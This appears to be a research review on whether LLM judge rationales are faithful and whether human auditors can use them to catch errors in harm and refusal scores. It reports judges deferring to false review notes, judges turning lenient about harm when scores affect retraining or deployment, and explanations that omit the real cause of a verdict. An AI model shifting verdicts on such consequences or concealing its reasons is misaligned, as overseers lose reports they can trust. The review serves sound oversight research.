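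Agentic judges, which can run code and inspect files before they decide, leave a longer record. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four of them a false note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The judges then reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and dataset. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had migrated, as it had also done without the note, but this time it failed the work.

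In 67% of the harmful changes by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, the judge stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the note, so an auditor who reads the record can see the contradiction. In the remaining cases, the judge invented support for the note or stopped looking once it found something that agreed with it, and these errors are harder to spot from the text. The two smaller open judges made them more often. The percentages are approximate because three language models classified the errors. The judges were also checking whether agents had finished their work, not whether an answer was harmful.

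When Brown and colleagues made Sonnet 4.6 cite an observed artefact for each requirement, harmful changes fell only from 18% to 16%. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews cut them to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the note happened to correct, from 30% to 12%.

A judge model may be able to discuss its biases when asked. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), judge models wrote effective critiques of bias in their own verdicts when instructed to look for it. Ordinary judging prompts are for explaining why one answer is better or why a response is harmful, not for finding bias in the verdict.

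### Judges of harm

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to an audit of harm scores. Three open judges labelled 1,520 responses "safe" or "unsafe". The responses stayed the same, but the system prompt was either neutral or added a consequence: low scores would get the tested model retrained, low scores would get it shut down, or high scores would get it deployed to millions of users.

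The largest drop in unsafe verdicts on harm benchmarks came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which labelled 33.1% of subtly harmful HarmBench responses unsafe under the neutral prompt and 23.3% when high scores meant wide deployment. In the paper's tables, 30 of 36 shifts on HarmBench were towards leniency, but only 16 of 36 were on WildGuard's data, where 13 were towards strictness and 7 were zero. DeepSeek-R1 ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some of its verdicts would have changed on a rerun with the same prompt.

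Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for any sign of the consequences and report none in 4,560 judgments. If that is right, a judge can become more lenient about harm for a reason that appears nowhere in its visible reasoning. But the count of zero is weaker evidence than the HarmBench shifts. The search looked for keywords, including "production", "consequence" and "permanently", which should appear now and then in reasoning about dangerous chemicals or violence, whatever the system prompt contains. Keyword searches can also return too many matches. One in *Beyond Accuracy* wrongly flagged five of 50 texts and missed none. A count of exactly zero could therefore mean that the model didn't state its reason or that the search didn't work. The full results table also accounts for only 3,460 of the 4,560 judgments.

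Developers of safety judges market explanations to reviewers. *RealGuard* (2026) describes a safety classifier that writes "audit explanations" to support human review, and its ethics section warns that these may mislead. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, argue that earlier attempts at explainable safety filters were not evaluated for faithfulness. Their own filter highlights the words that justify its label, and they report that these highlights pass a faithfulness evaluation. However, highlighted words are closer to an evidence excerpt than to a rationale, and the filter screens users' prompts instead of scoring a model's answers.

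Length also matters because one sentence can't list everything that affected a score, even if everything in it is true. The judge prompt in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) includes instructions to spend minimal time on the rationale and to return one concise sentence before a score from 0 to 5.

### Reasoning first makes some judges more accurate

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen 3 models as judges with reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning raised the average accuracy of the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, by about 10 points. It also made that model's verdicts more consistent when the researchers added irrelevant cues. For example, when they added a false claim that 90% of people preferred one answer, reasoning raised consistency from about 87% to 92%.

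Safety was the exception. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on safety comparisons from 84.2% to 87.7%, but a detailed safety rubric without reasoning raised it to 95.3%. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing from reasoning and 13 percentage points from the rubric. The smallest model scored below 50% with either method. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that safety scoring depends on applying a specific policy, which a rubric spells out but free reasoning may not. A frontier judge might respond differently to reasoning and rubrics.

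Better accuracy would not show that the reasoning is faithful. Writing more text gives a model more computation before it answers, and this could help even if the words don't describe what determines the verdict. Accuracy is also an average over many items, while faithfulness concerns the cause of a particular verdict. A judge that writes careful paragraphs about correctness and then picks the longer answer will score well on any test where longer answers are usually better.

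*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) runs a more direct test by planting, in a model's private reasoning, a reason for leaving an expected item out of a list. It then asks the model why the item is missing and sorts the replies by whether they disclose the planted reason, make up another, or evade the question. As the title indicates, reasoning can influence an answer without the model's later explanation mentioning it. So even if a judge's private reasoning drives its verdicts, the summary an auditor sees may not reflect that reasoning.

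### Can an unfaithful rationale still help?

A defender of rationales could argue that they help auditors check whether a verdict is right even if they don't state what produced it. If a rationale points to step four of a recipe for a dangerous chemical, the auditor can read that step and check the verdict against it, even if the tone of the answer or a stray label produced the verdict.

This reply works well for a single verdict. The moss rationale's false claim about "only general caution" reveals the judge's error, whatever caused the judge to write it. Invented evidence can also reveal an error if the auditor looks for the evidence and finds that it doesn't exist.

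However, the reply works only for claims that the auditor can check against the answer, the rubric or a source. That excludes claims like "the overall intent is malicious" and confident statements about an unfamiliar weapon. True claims can also support a wrong verdict, as the claim about the apology did in the moss example, and checking every claim won't reveal a decisive passage that the rationale leaves out.

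A faithful explanation isn't necessarily useful either. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied explanations of denied requests, such as applications for public housing. In one example, a family had too many assets and owned a suitable home, either of which disqualified it. The explanation cited only the assets. That reason was true, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be denied again. In six of seven rule systems, when a denial had several independent reasons, fixing just one of them almost never changed the outcome.

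An auditor can also overturn a correct verdict because its rationale is wrong. Suppose a response contains a quoted slur, which the policy allows, and instructions for fraud, which it prohibits. The judge model marks the response as a violation but cites only the slur in its rationale. The auditor sees that the slur is allowed and overturns the verdict, even though the fraud instructions make it correct. Refuting a rationale removes only one argument for a verdict, so the auditor still has to score the response.

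Unfaithful rationales are hardest to defend when the aim is to repair the judge. A team that wants to know why its judge over-reports refusals might read 50 rationales and sort the stated reasons. If the rationales omit the real cause, the team will rewrite the wrong part of the rubric, and the errors will continue.

### What silence about a bias can tell an auditor

A rationale that mentions no irrelevant influence is weak evidence that there was none. How weak depends on how often the judge would mention an influence that was really there. By Bayes' rule,

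$$\frac{P(\text{influenced} \mid \text{silent})}{P(\text{not influenced} \mid \text{silent})} = \frac{P(\text{influenced})}{P(\text{not influenced})} \times \frac{P(\text{silent} \mid \text{influenced})}{P(\text{silent} \mid \text{not influenced})}$$

None of GPT-4o's rationales mentioned the date labels, so the last fraction is 1. If the auditor thought beforehand that the date had affected 30% of verdicts, the estimate after reading a rationale that doesn't mention it is still 30%. Suppose a different judge mentions the label in 60% of the verdicts it affects and in 10% of the others. A rationale from this judge that doesn't mention the label lowers the estimate from 30% to 16%, which is useful but doesn't rule out an effect. Auditors rarely know these rates for their own judge.

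A rationale that mentions a label deserves a closer look, but the mention doesn't prove that the label changed the verdict, as Qwen3-235B's remarks about ethnicity show. An auditor can only check whether the rationale's claims about the response are true, whether the rule it states is in the policy, and whether its conclusion matches the recorded verdict.

To find out what caused a verdict, someone has to change the suspected cause and run the judge again. For the moss reply, that means deleting only "I'm sorry, but" and scoring both versions several times, since a single changed verdict could be chance. If the verdict regularly changes from "refused" to "answered", the apology caused the "refused" verdict.

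## When do explanations make people rely too much on AI advice?

An unfaithful rationale does little damage if auditors check it against the answer before they accept the verdict. Researchers have run many experiments on whether people check advice that comes with an explanation, using tasks from sorting beer reviews to diagnosing hospital patients. No participants in the experiments below reviewed harm or refusal scores, so the results are indirect evidence about auditors.

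### More acceptance of right and wrong advice alike

Early studies often found that explanations made people more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the AI in those studies was usually much better at the task than the participants, so anything that made people defer to it would raise their accuracy. In one study of fake reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87% and people with the AI's help 75%, so the assisted group would have done better by accepting all of the AI's answers.

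Bansal and colleagues therefore picked questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and others answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions.

Everyone who received advice saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some groups also saw an explanation. An audit study needs a similar comparison, between a verdict alone and a verdict with a rationale. For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words or phrases. For the LSAT, the researchers wrote an argument of one or two sentences for the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong. These arguments look a lot like judge rationales, although they are about LSAT questions rather than harm.

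The AI's advice made people more accurate, but no type of explanation significantly improved overall accuracy beyond showing the AI's answer and confidence on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights for that answer.

On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so their average accuracy stayed about the same. If the same pattern held in an audit, auditors would wrongly overturn fewer of the judge model's correct verdicts but also catch fewer of its mistakes.

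Explanations had the opposite effect on book reviews. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned after each item whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. In written comments, 30% of the book-review group reported mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 11% of the LSAT group. Auditors rarely find out whether each of their decisions was right, so they have less chance to learn when a judge is unreliable.

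Only 2% of LSAT participants and 17% of participants on the review tasks reported using the explanations to check the AI's reasoning.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

In that experiment, the advice was on the screen from the start, which may have anchored people to it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three ways to make people think first. Their 199 participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

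Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The researchers call the last three designs cognitive forcing.

When the AI was wrong, people with no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time. People who were shown the AI's advice and explanation right away found it 8% of the time, and those in the cognitive forcing groups found it 27% of the time. Cognitive forcing also reduced how often people accepted the AI's wrong ingredient, from 64% to 48%. Some of that 64% isn't strictly overreliance, because about half of the people with no AI also got these meals wrong. The drop from 49% to 8% is a better measure of how much the advice reduced accuracy.

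Across all meals, however, accuracy was almost the same, at 56% with immediate advice and 57% with forcing. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these figures imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. People seem to have rejected more bad advice and a little more good advice. That could suit an audit, where the aim is to find errors, but a team that looked only at overall accuracy would see little benefit.

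Making a choice before seeing the advice resembles an auditor reviewing a case blind and then looking at the judge's output. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than the other two. Because no group saw advice without an explanation, the experiment also can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice.

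### When checking is worth the effort

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people rarely think through each explanation and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue, by contrast, that people weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit and accept advice unchecked when checking doesn't seem worthwhile. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easier.

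They tested this in five maze-solving studies with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the right one 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, on a 50 by 50 grid, but not in small or medium ones. The largest mazes were tedious to solve but fairly easy to check with a path to follow. Written directions such as "left, up, right" gave the same information but did not help even in the largest mazes, because people had to trace each step themselves. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version. Overreliance also fell when the bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents.

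Vasconcelos and colleagues state their account in words. A simplified version for audits is that a check is worthwhile when

$$C < e \times d \times V$$

where $C$ is the cost of checking a verdict, $e$ is the auditor's estimate of the chance that it is wrong, $d$ is the chance that a check would reveal the error, and $V$ is the value of catching it. Suppose an auditor thinks that 5% of verdicts are wrong, expects a check to reveal 80% of errors, and would gladly spend 30 minutes to catch one. The right-hand side is then 1.2 minutes. A two-minute check isn't worth it, but if a rationale points to the decisive passage and cuts the check to 30 seconds, it is.

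A rationale can also change $e$. If a confident argument persuades the same auditor that only 1% of verdicts like this are wrong, the right-hand side falls to about 14 seconds, and even the 30-second check no longer seems worthwhile. So a rationale can make checking cheaper and still lead to less of it. (These figures are invented.)

The maze studies give little support for this persuasive effect, because people who saw written directions relied on wrong answers about as much as people who saw no explanation. But those directions only listed turns. Judge rationales are closer to the LSAT explanations that Bansal and colleagues tested, which were arguments, and people accepted more wrong answers after reading them.

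The cost-benefit account predicts that rationales help little with refusal scores on short answers. The moss reply takes seconds to read, about as long as the rationale, so the rationale saves almost no effort. With a long agent transcript, a rationale can save more, because the auditor can go straight to the message the judge cites, such as the one in which the agent deleted a file. For harm scores, the saving depends on the auditor's knowledge. A pointer to step four of a chemical recipe saves a chemist a lot of reading, but someone who can't tell whether step four is dangerous still has most of the work to do.

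The mazes were also a best case for catching mistakes, because the explanation of a wrong answer always contained a visible error. A judge's rationale for a wrong verdict, however, may contain only true statements.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) similarly argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. A path through a maze does this, and so does a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that gives Einstein's birthplace. A list of the words that most influenced a classifier usually doesn't, because it describes how the AI reached its answer without showing whether the answer is right.

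Fok and Weld sorted published experiments by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In all five experiments where they did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Most of the other experiments didn't show this gain. Three did, but it was unclear whether the explanations caused it, because people did as well when shown only the AI's answer and confidence. One of the experiments without the gain used highlighted words to help people detect toxic text, which is the closest of these tasks to harm scoring. This is weaker evidence than a new experiment would be, because the studies' results were already known when Fok and Weld classified them.

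They also point out that verification may work in only one direction. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that there isn't one. The same asymmetry applies to verdicts about harm and refusal, because some depend on something being present in the answer and others on it being absent.

| Verdict | What it claims about the answer | Can one quoted passage establish it? |
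|---|---|---|
| Harmful | It contains dangerous help | Often, if the auditor can recognise the danger |
| Not harmful | It contains no dangerous help | No, the auditor has to read the whole answer |
| Answered | It contains useful help | Usually |
| Refused | It contains no useful help | No, the auditor has to read the whole answer |

By this reasoning, rationales should help most with false "harmful" verdicts and least with missed harm. They would have done little to help auditors catch Qwen2.5-7B's errors in Gao's study, because nearly all of them were missed harm. The HarmBench classifier's errors there were mostly false alarms, and if it had quoted the passage it flagged, an auditor could often have seen that the passage was harmless.

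The "refused" verdict in the moss example means that the reply contains no help. The sentence about boiling water is enough to refute that, but a rationale for "refused" is unlikely to quote it, so the auditor has to find it in the reply.

Fok and Weld also conjecture that when a question has several possible answers, an explanation would help more if it covered each of them. If the question is which of a maze's three exits is closest, showing the shortest path only to the AI's chosen exit helps little, because the person would still have to work out the other two. Showing the shortest path to each exit would let the person compare them. For a refusal score, the equivalent would be a rationale that gives the best evidence for "refused" and the best evidence for "answered".

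### An experiment in which explanations helped

A recent experiment with LSAT questions provides clear evidence that written explanations can help people reject wrong answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave ten questions to 80 science and engineering students and paid them for each correct answer. ChatGPT-5 supplied the advice, and the researchers chose questions so that it was right on six and wrong on four. They randomly assigned 20 students to each of four displays.

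| What the students saw | Accepted the AI's right answers | Recovered from its wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5 explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With ChatGPT-5's explanations, students accepted more of the AI's right answers and more often replaced its wrong answers with the right ones. They were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. If rationales worked like this in an audit, they would raise the catch rate and lower the false overturn rate.

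Most of the gain in accuracy came from people accepting right answers more often. Acceptance rose by 26.7 points on the six in ten questions where the AI was right, which added 16 points to accuracy. Recovery rose by 20 points on the four in ten where it was wrong, which added 8. The group without explanations had rejected or missed more than a third of the right answers, which left a lot of room for improvement.

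The recovery result is also less certain than the accuracy result. Twenty students with four wrong answers each make 80 chances to recover, and students recovered in 22 of 80 without explanations and 38 of 80 with them. If the responses were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 5 to 35 percentage points. Responses from the same student are probably related, so the true uncertainty may be larger. The paper also reports identical test statistics for the differences in recovery and in accuracy, which looks like a copying error.

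The experiment also had no unaided group, so it can't show how many of the wrong answers students would have avoided on their own. Even the best group corrected fewer than half of them.

The prompt may be part of the reason explanations worked here when they had failed on Bansal and colleagues' LSAT questions. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for a short note on every answer option, describing the option's content and how it related to the argument. They showed the output unedited, so students apparently had a note on the right option even when ChatGPT-5 had picked another. This is close to the format that Fok and Weld expected to work. A typical judge rationale lacks this advantage because it gives the case for only one verdict.

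LSAT questions also contain everything needed to answer them, so a reader who sees why an option follows from the argument can be fairly sure it is right. Some refusal scores can be checked the same way, including the score for the moss reply once the auditor has the rubric. Many harm scores can't, because they depend on whether a chemical procedure would work or how a policy treats a borderline case.

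The explanations may have made hard text easier to understand. LSAT options are dense, and many of the students may have been reading in a second language, since the study was run largely from Israel and recruited them through university mailing lists. Auditors who read ordinary chatbot answers in their own language would gain less from a paraphrase.

Cohen and colleagues' other experiments fit these explanations but don't prove them. In one, 100 students solved visual pattern puzzles, and those who saw written explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from only 16.2% of its wrong answers. This was the lowest rate of any group with AI help, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

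In another study, 27 students answered a puzzle, saw the AI's answer and then saw an explanation, with a chance to change their minds each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the answer but rose after the explanation.

The prompt for these puzzles asked Claude to explain only the choice it thought best. That could explain why the results differ from the LSAT results, but so could the visual format or the different model. Cohen and colleagues say their experiments cannot isolate the cause. A direct test would use the same task and model throughout and vary only whether the explanation covers one answer or all of them.

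### Clinicians and biased models

Most of these participants were crowd workers or students, and experts might be better at spotting a bad explanation. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with hospital clinicians. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it. Some descriptions came with predictions from an ordinary AI model and some with those from a deliberately biased one. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

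In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, ordinary AI predictions with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4% over their baseline. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3%, and explanations did not mitigate the drop.

The explanations highlighted parts of medical images. Some highlights were clues to the bias because they marked features irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Clinicians had the training to know that bone density doesn't reveal pneumonia, but the highlights still didn't help them recover from the biased advice.

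This is a warning for teams that expect expert auditors to notice when a judge relies on something irrelevant. It is less informative about written rationales, because a highlighted patch on an image shows which area the model used but leaves the clinician to work out why and what that implies. A sentence such as "the patient is over 80, so this is pneumonia" would make the faulty rule much easier to see, just as a rationale can expose a judge that applies the wrong policy.

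An experiment with neurosurgeons also found little extra benefit from visual explanations. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% with no AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with predictions plus highlighted regions. The gain from adding highlighted regions was not statistically significant, and these averages don't show how the neurosurgeons did when the AI was wrong.

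### When people with AI beat either one alone

An auditor's skill relative to the judge's may matter more than whether the auditor sees a rationale. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed differences in Hedges' $g$, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

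Overall, people with AI help did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.23$). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI ($g = 0.46$), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g = -0.54$).

One group of researchers tested people on two tasks, using the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on both. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When detecting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

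For audits, this predicts that showing auditors a judge's output will improve the final labels if the auditors score more accurately than the judge. An ordinary auditor should be much better than a chat model that misses most harmful answers, but a generalist reviewing a frontier judge's verdicts on malicious code may not be better than that judge. However, these results concern overall accuracy, and the final labels can be more accurate overall even if the auditors miss most of the judge's errors.

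Explanations made no significant difference across the 106 experiments, and neither did showing the AI's confidence. This is only weak evidence that explanations are harmless. The analysis compared different experiments, so differences between tasks could hide an effect. The average could also be near zero if explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

Fok and Weld define reliance as appropriate when a person accepts advice from an AI that they expect to be more accurate than they are. By that standard, an auditor who accepts every verdict without checking may be behaving sensibly if the judge is right 95% of the time. But it is a failure in an audit, because the team is paying the auditor to find the 5% of verdicts that are wrong.

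### Which results predate current language models

Most of this evidence is older than the judges that teams now use. Bansal and colleagues used a small text classifier, and people wrote its LSAT explanations. Buçinca and colleagues simulated their AI, as did Vasconcelos and colleagues. The clinician study ran from April 2022 to January 2023 with image-based models, and the 2024 meta-analysis covers experiments published from January 2020 to June 2023. Among the individual experiments described here, only Cohen and colleagues' used explanations from large language models.

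The cost-benefit account should carry over best, because it concerns people's effort and doesn't depend on how the AI works. Explanations may have become more persuasive. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people mistake language models' fluent, confident prose for a sign of reliability, but this is a position paper and doesn't test judge rationales. Newer models may also write explanations that are more accurate and easier to check, as the LSAT results suggest, so overreliance could increase or decrease overall.

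*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer meta-analysis limited to generative AI, used AI agents to find and extract results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.35$). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments.

This time, experiments in which the AI explained its answers did show larger gains over people working alone than experiments without explanations ($p = 0.002$). The researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they caution that the link may reflect other features of those experiments. The gains also combine right and wrong advice, so they could come entirely from people accepting more of an accurate AI's answers, which would not raise an auditor's catch rate.

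## Can readers spot a flawed rationale?

The experiments on advice measured whether people reached the right answer, but not whether they noticed faults in the explanations. An auditor must notice such faults if a rationale is to expose a judge model's error. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* by planting flaws in model-written reasoning and asking readers whether it contained an error.

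The researchers used 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture, a short text and a benchmark label of acceptable or unacceptable. For each scenario, they prepared one verdict that matched the label and one that contradicted it, with step-by-step reasoning for each. They left some of the reasoning unchanged. In the rest, they edited a sentence that mattered to the verdict by deleting it (omission), reversing it so that it clashed with another step (contradiction), or adding something found in neither the picture nor the text (invented detail).

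Each of 800 crowd workers saw one item. They answered a yes-or-no question about whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Average agreement | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
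| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers didn't have to say where the error was, so some of them may have objected to something other than the planted flaw. If 15.5% of readers would have reported an error anyway, the share who noticed the flaw is

$$\frac{\text{reported} - 0.155}{1 - 0.155}$$

which gives about 28% for omissions, 63% for contradictions and 60% for invented details.

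As in an audit, readers had a verdict, an argument for it and the material it was about. But they were not trained auditors and had no rubric, and each had only one item, so they could not learn which flaws were common or get tired. They also knew to look for errors in the reasoning. The median participant took 6.8 minutes, a pace at which 100 verdicts would take more than 11 hours.

### The same flaws in the moss example

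The judge wrongly labelled the moss reply "refused". Here are three invented rationales for that verdict, each with one of the flaws.

| Flaw | Rationale for "refused" | How an auditor could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "The assistant explains how to kill the moss with boiling water. It offers no way to remove the moss, so it refuses." | Read the rationale |
| Invented detail | "The assistant apologises and tells the user to hire a gardener instead, so it withholds the help." | Look for the gardener in the reply |
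| Omission | "The assistant apologises and states that it can't recommend a chemical treatment without knowing what grows nearby, so it withholds the help." | Read the whole reply |

An auditor can spot the contradiction without reading the reply and can catch the invented gardener with a quick search of it. But the third rationale accurately reports the apology and the remark about chemicals, so checking those claims won't lead the auditor to the sentence about boiling water.

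The auditor would probably see that sentence anyway in a reply this short, but might miss it in a long agent transcript, where the compliant half could be fifty messages away.

Models produce this kind of flaw without anyone planting it. Park and colleagues also examined unedited reasoning from six models and found that omissions were the most common flaw. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), models that had to explain a wrong answer often reframed the question or chose details that favoured the answer. These explanations made wrong answers look right to both people and model evaluators.

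The 39.4% figure is still a poor predictor of how often readers would notice an omission like the one in the moss rationale. The planted omissions removed a step from an argument, and Park and colleagues note that some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to state. The moss rationale leaves out evidence against its own verdict. That gap is more serious, and it could be easier or harder to notice.

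### Agreeing with the verdict and missing the flaw

Readers who agreed more with a verdict reported fewer errors in the reasoning ($r = -0.29$), as did readers who trusted the system more ($r = -0.45$). Among readers of flawed reasoning, those who missed the flaw rated their agreement with the verdict 4.08 on average, close to the 4.21 for reasoning without flaws. Those who reported an error rated it 3.30.

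The correlation may arise because people stop checking once they like the verdict, or because noticing an error makes them agree less. The second explanation is quite plausible because readers had to decide about errors before they rated their agreement. A third factor, such as a general distrust of AI, could also lead someone both to report errors and to reject verdicts. Park and colleagues say their findings do not show that agreement reduces attention.

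The two verdicts per scenario give better evidence, because the researchers, not the readers, decided which verdict each reader saw.

| Reasoning | Errors reported when the verdict was right | Errors reported when the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

"Right" here means only that the verdict matched the benchmark's label. When the verdict was wrong, people reported more errors of every kind, even in clean reasoning, but they were little better at telling flawed reasoning from clean. For omissions, the gap in reported errors between flawed and clean reasoning fell from 27 points with a right verdict to 21 with a wrong one. For the other two flaws, it grew by only 4 points. So people seem to become more suspicious when they dislike a verdict, but not much more discerning. The comparison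 is imperfect because the arguments for opposite verdicts also differ, and a "clean" argument for a wrong verdict may contain a step that a reader rightly doubts.

If auditors behave this way, they will question the rationale most when they already disagree with the verdict and so have reason to overturn it anyway. They will question it least when a wrong verdict looks right, such as "refused" for a response that apologizes.

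The agreement ratings are somewhat reassuring. When the reasoning was clean, readers' agreement averaged 2.54 for wrong verdicts and 5.86 for right ones, so the reasoning did not persuade most of them to accept a verdict they disliked. But these readers had their own moral intuitions, whereas a generalist reading a rationale about malicious code may have no independent view. The study also had no group that saw verdicts without reasoning, so it can't show whether the reasoning raised agreement at all.

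### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied the tone at random. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "appears", and confident ones used "definitely", "obvious" and "without doubt". Readers reported errors in 50.4% of hedged items, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones.

These rates seem to include clean reasoning, because they average 46%, whereas the rates for the three kinds of flawed reasoning alone average 58%. Part of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms, which would not hurt an auditor. However, the researchers report that the effect was largest for omissions, where readers had the least information.

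Confident wording had no measurable effect on agreement or trust. A survey of auditors' trust in the judge could therefore show no difference between confident and cautious wording, even if auditors were questioning the confidently worded rationales less.

### Readers who do better, and some who may not

People are better at finding flaws when they can check each step. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people each checked ten solutions to school maths problems. They detected 73.5% of errors with ordinary step-by-step text and 85.6% with an interactive diagram of the steps, which also took slightly less time. Arithmetic is an easy case because a reader can redo the sum. Errors were also common in this study, where 450 of the 500 solutions in the pool were flawed, whereas an auditor of a good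 judge may read dozens of sound rationales before finding a flawed one.

More structure doesn't always help readers find errors in a rationale. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six reasoning formats with 50 participants. Participants preferred reasoning laid out as a plan or a list of subproblems, but they were better at finding errors in a plain chain of steps. With the formats they preferred, they also flagged more errors in correct reasoning, and they showed high trust and little willingness to verify. Auditors' preferences are therefore a poor basis for choosing a format.

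Omissions may not always be the hardest flaw for people to catch. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite this as a sign that human reviewers don't share the blind spot for omissions that the paper reports in models. Physicians know what a message should contain, so they can check for what is missing. A detailed rubric might help an auditor do the same, but the physicians still missed most of the omissions and most of the errors.

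The study closest to harm scoring is *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023). GPT-3 wrote explanations for both hateful and harmless posts, and 2,400 respondents rated them highly for fluency, persuasiveness and logical soundness. The researchers warn that a persuasive explanation could convince a moderator that a harmless post is hateful. However, ratings of persuasiveness are weaker evidence than readers' actual decisions, and GPT-3 is much less capable than current judge models.

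### Could a second model check the rationales?

A team might ask another model to screen rationales before people read them. When Park and colleagues gave the flawed reasoning from their study to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the models found 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of omissions. When one model had five attempts at each omission, it detected only 42% of them at least once, so asking again would not fix the problem.

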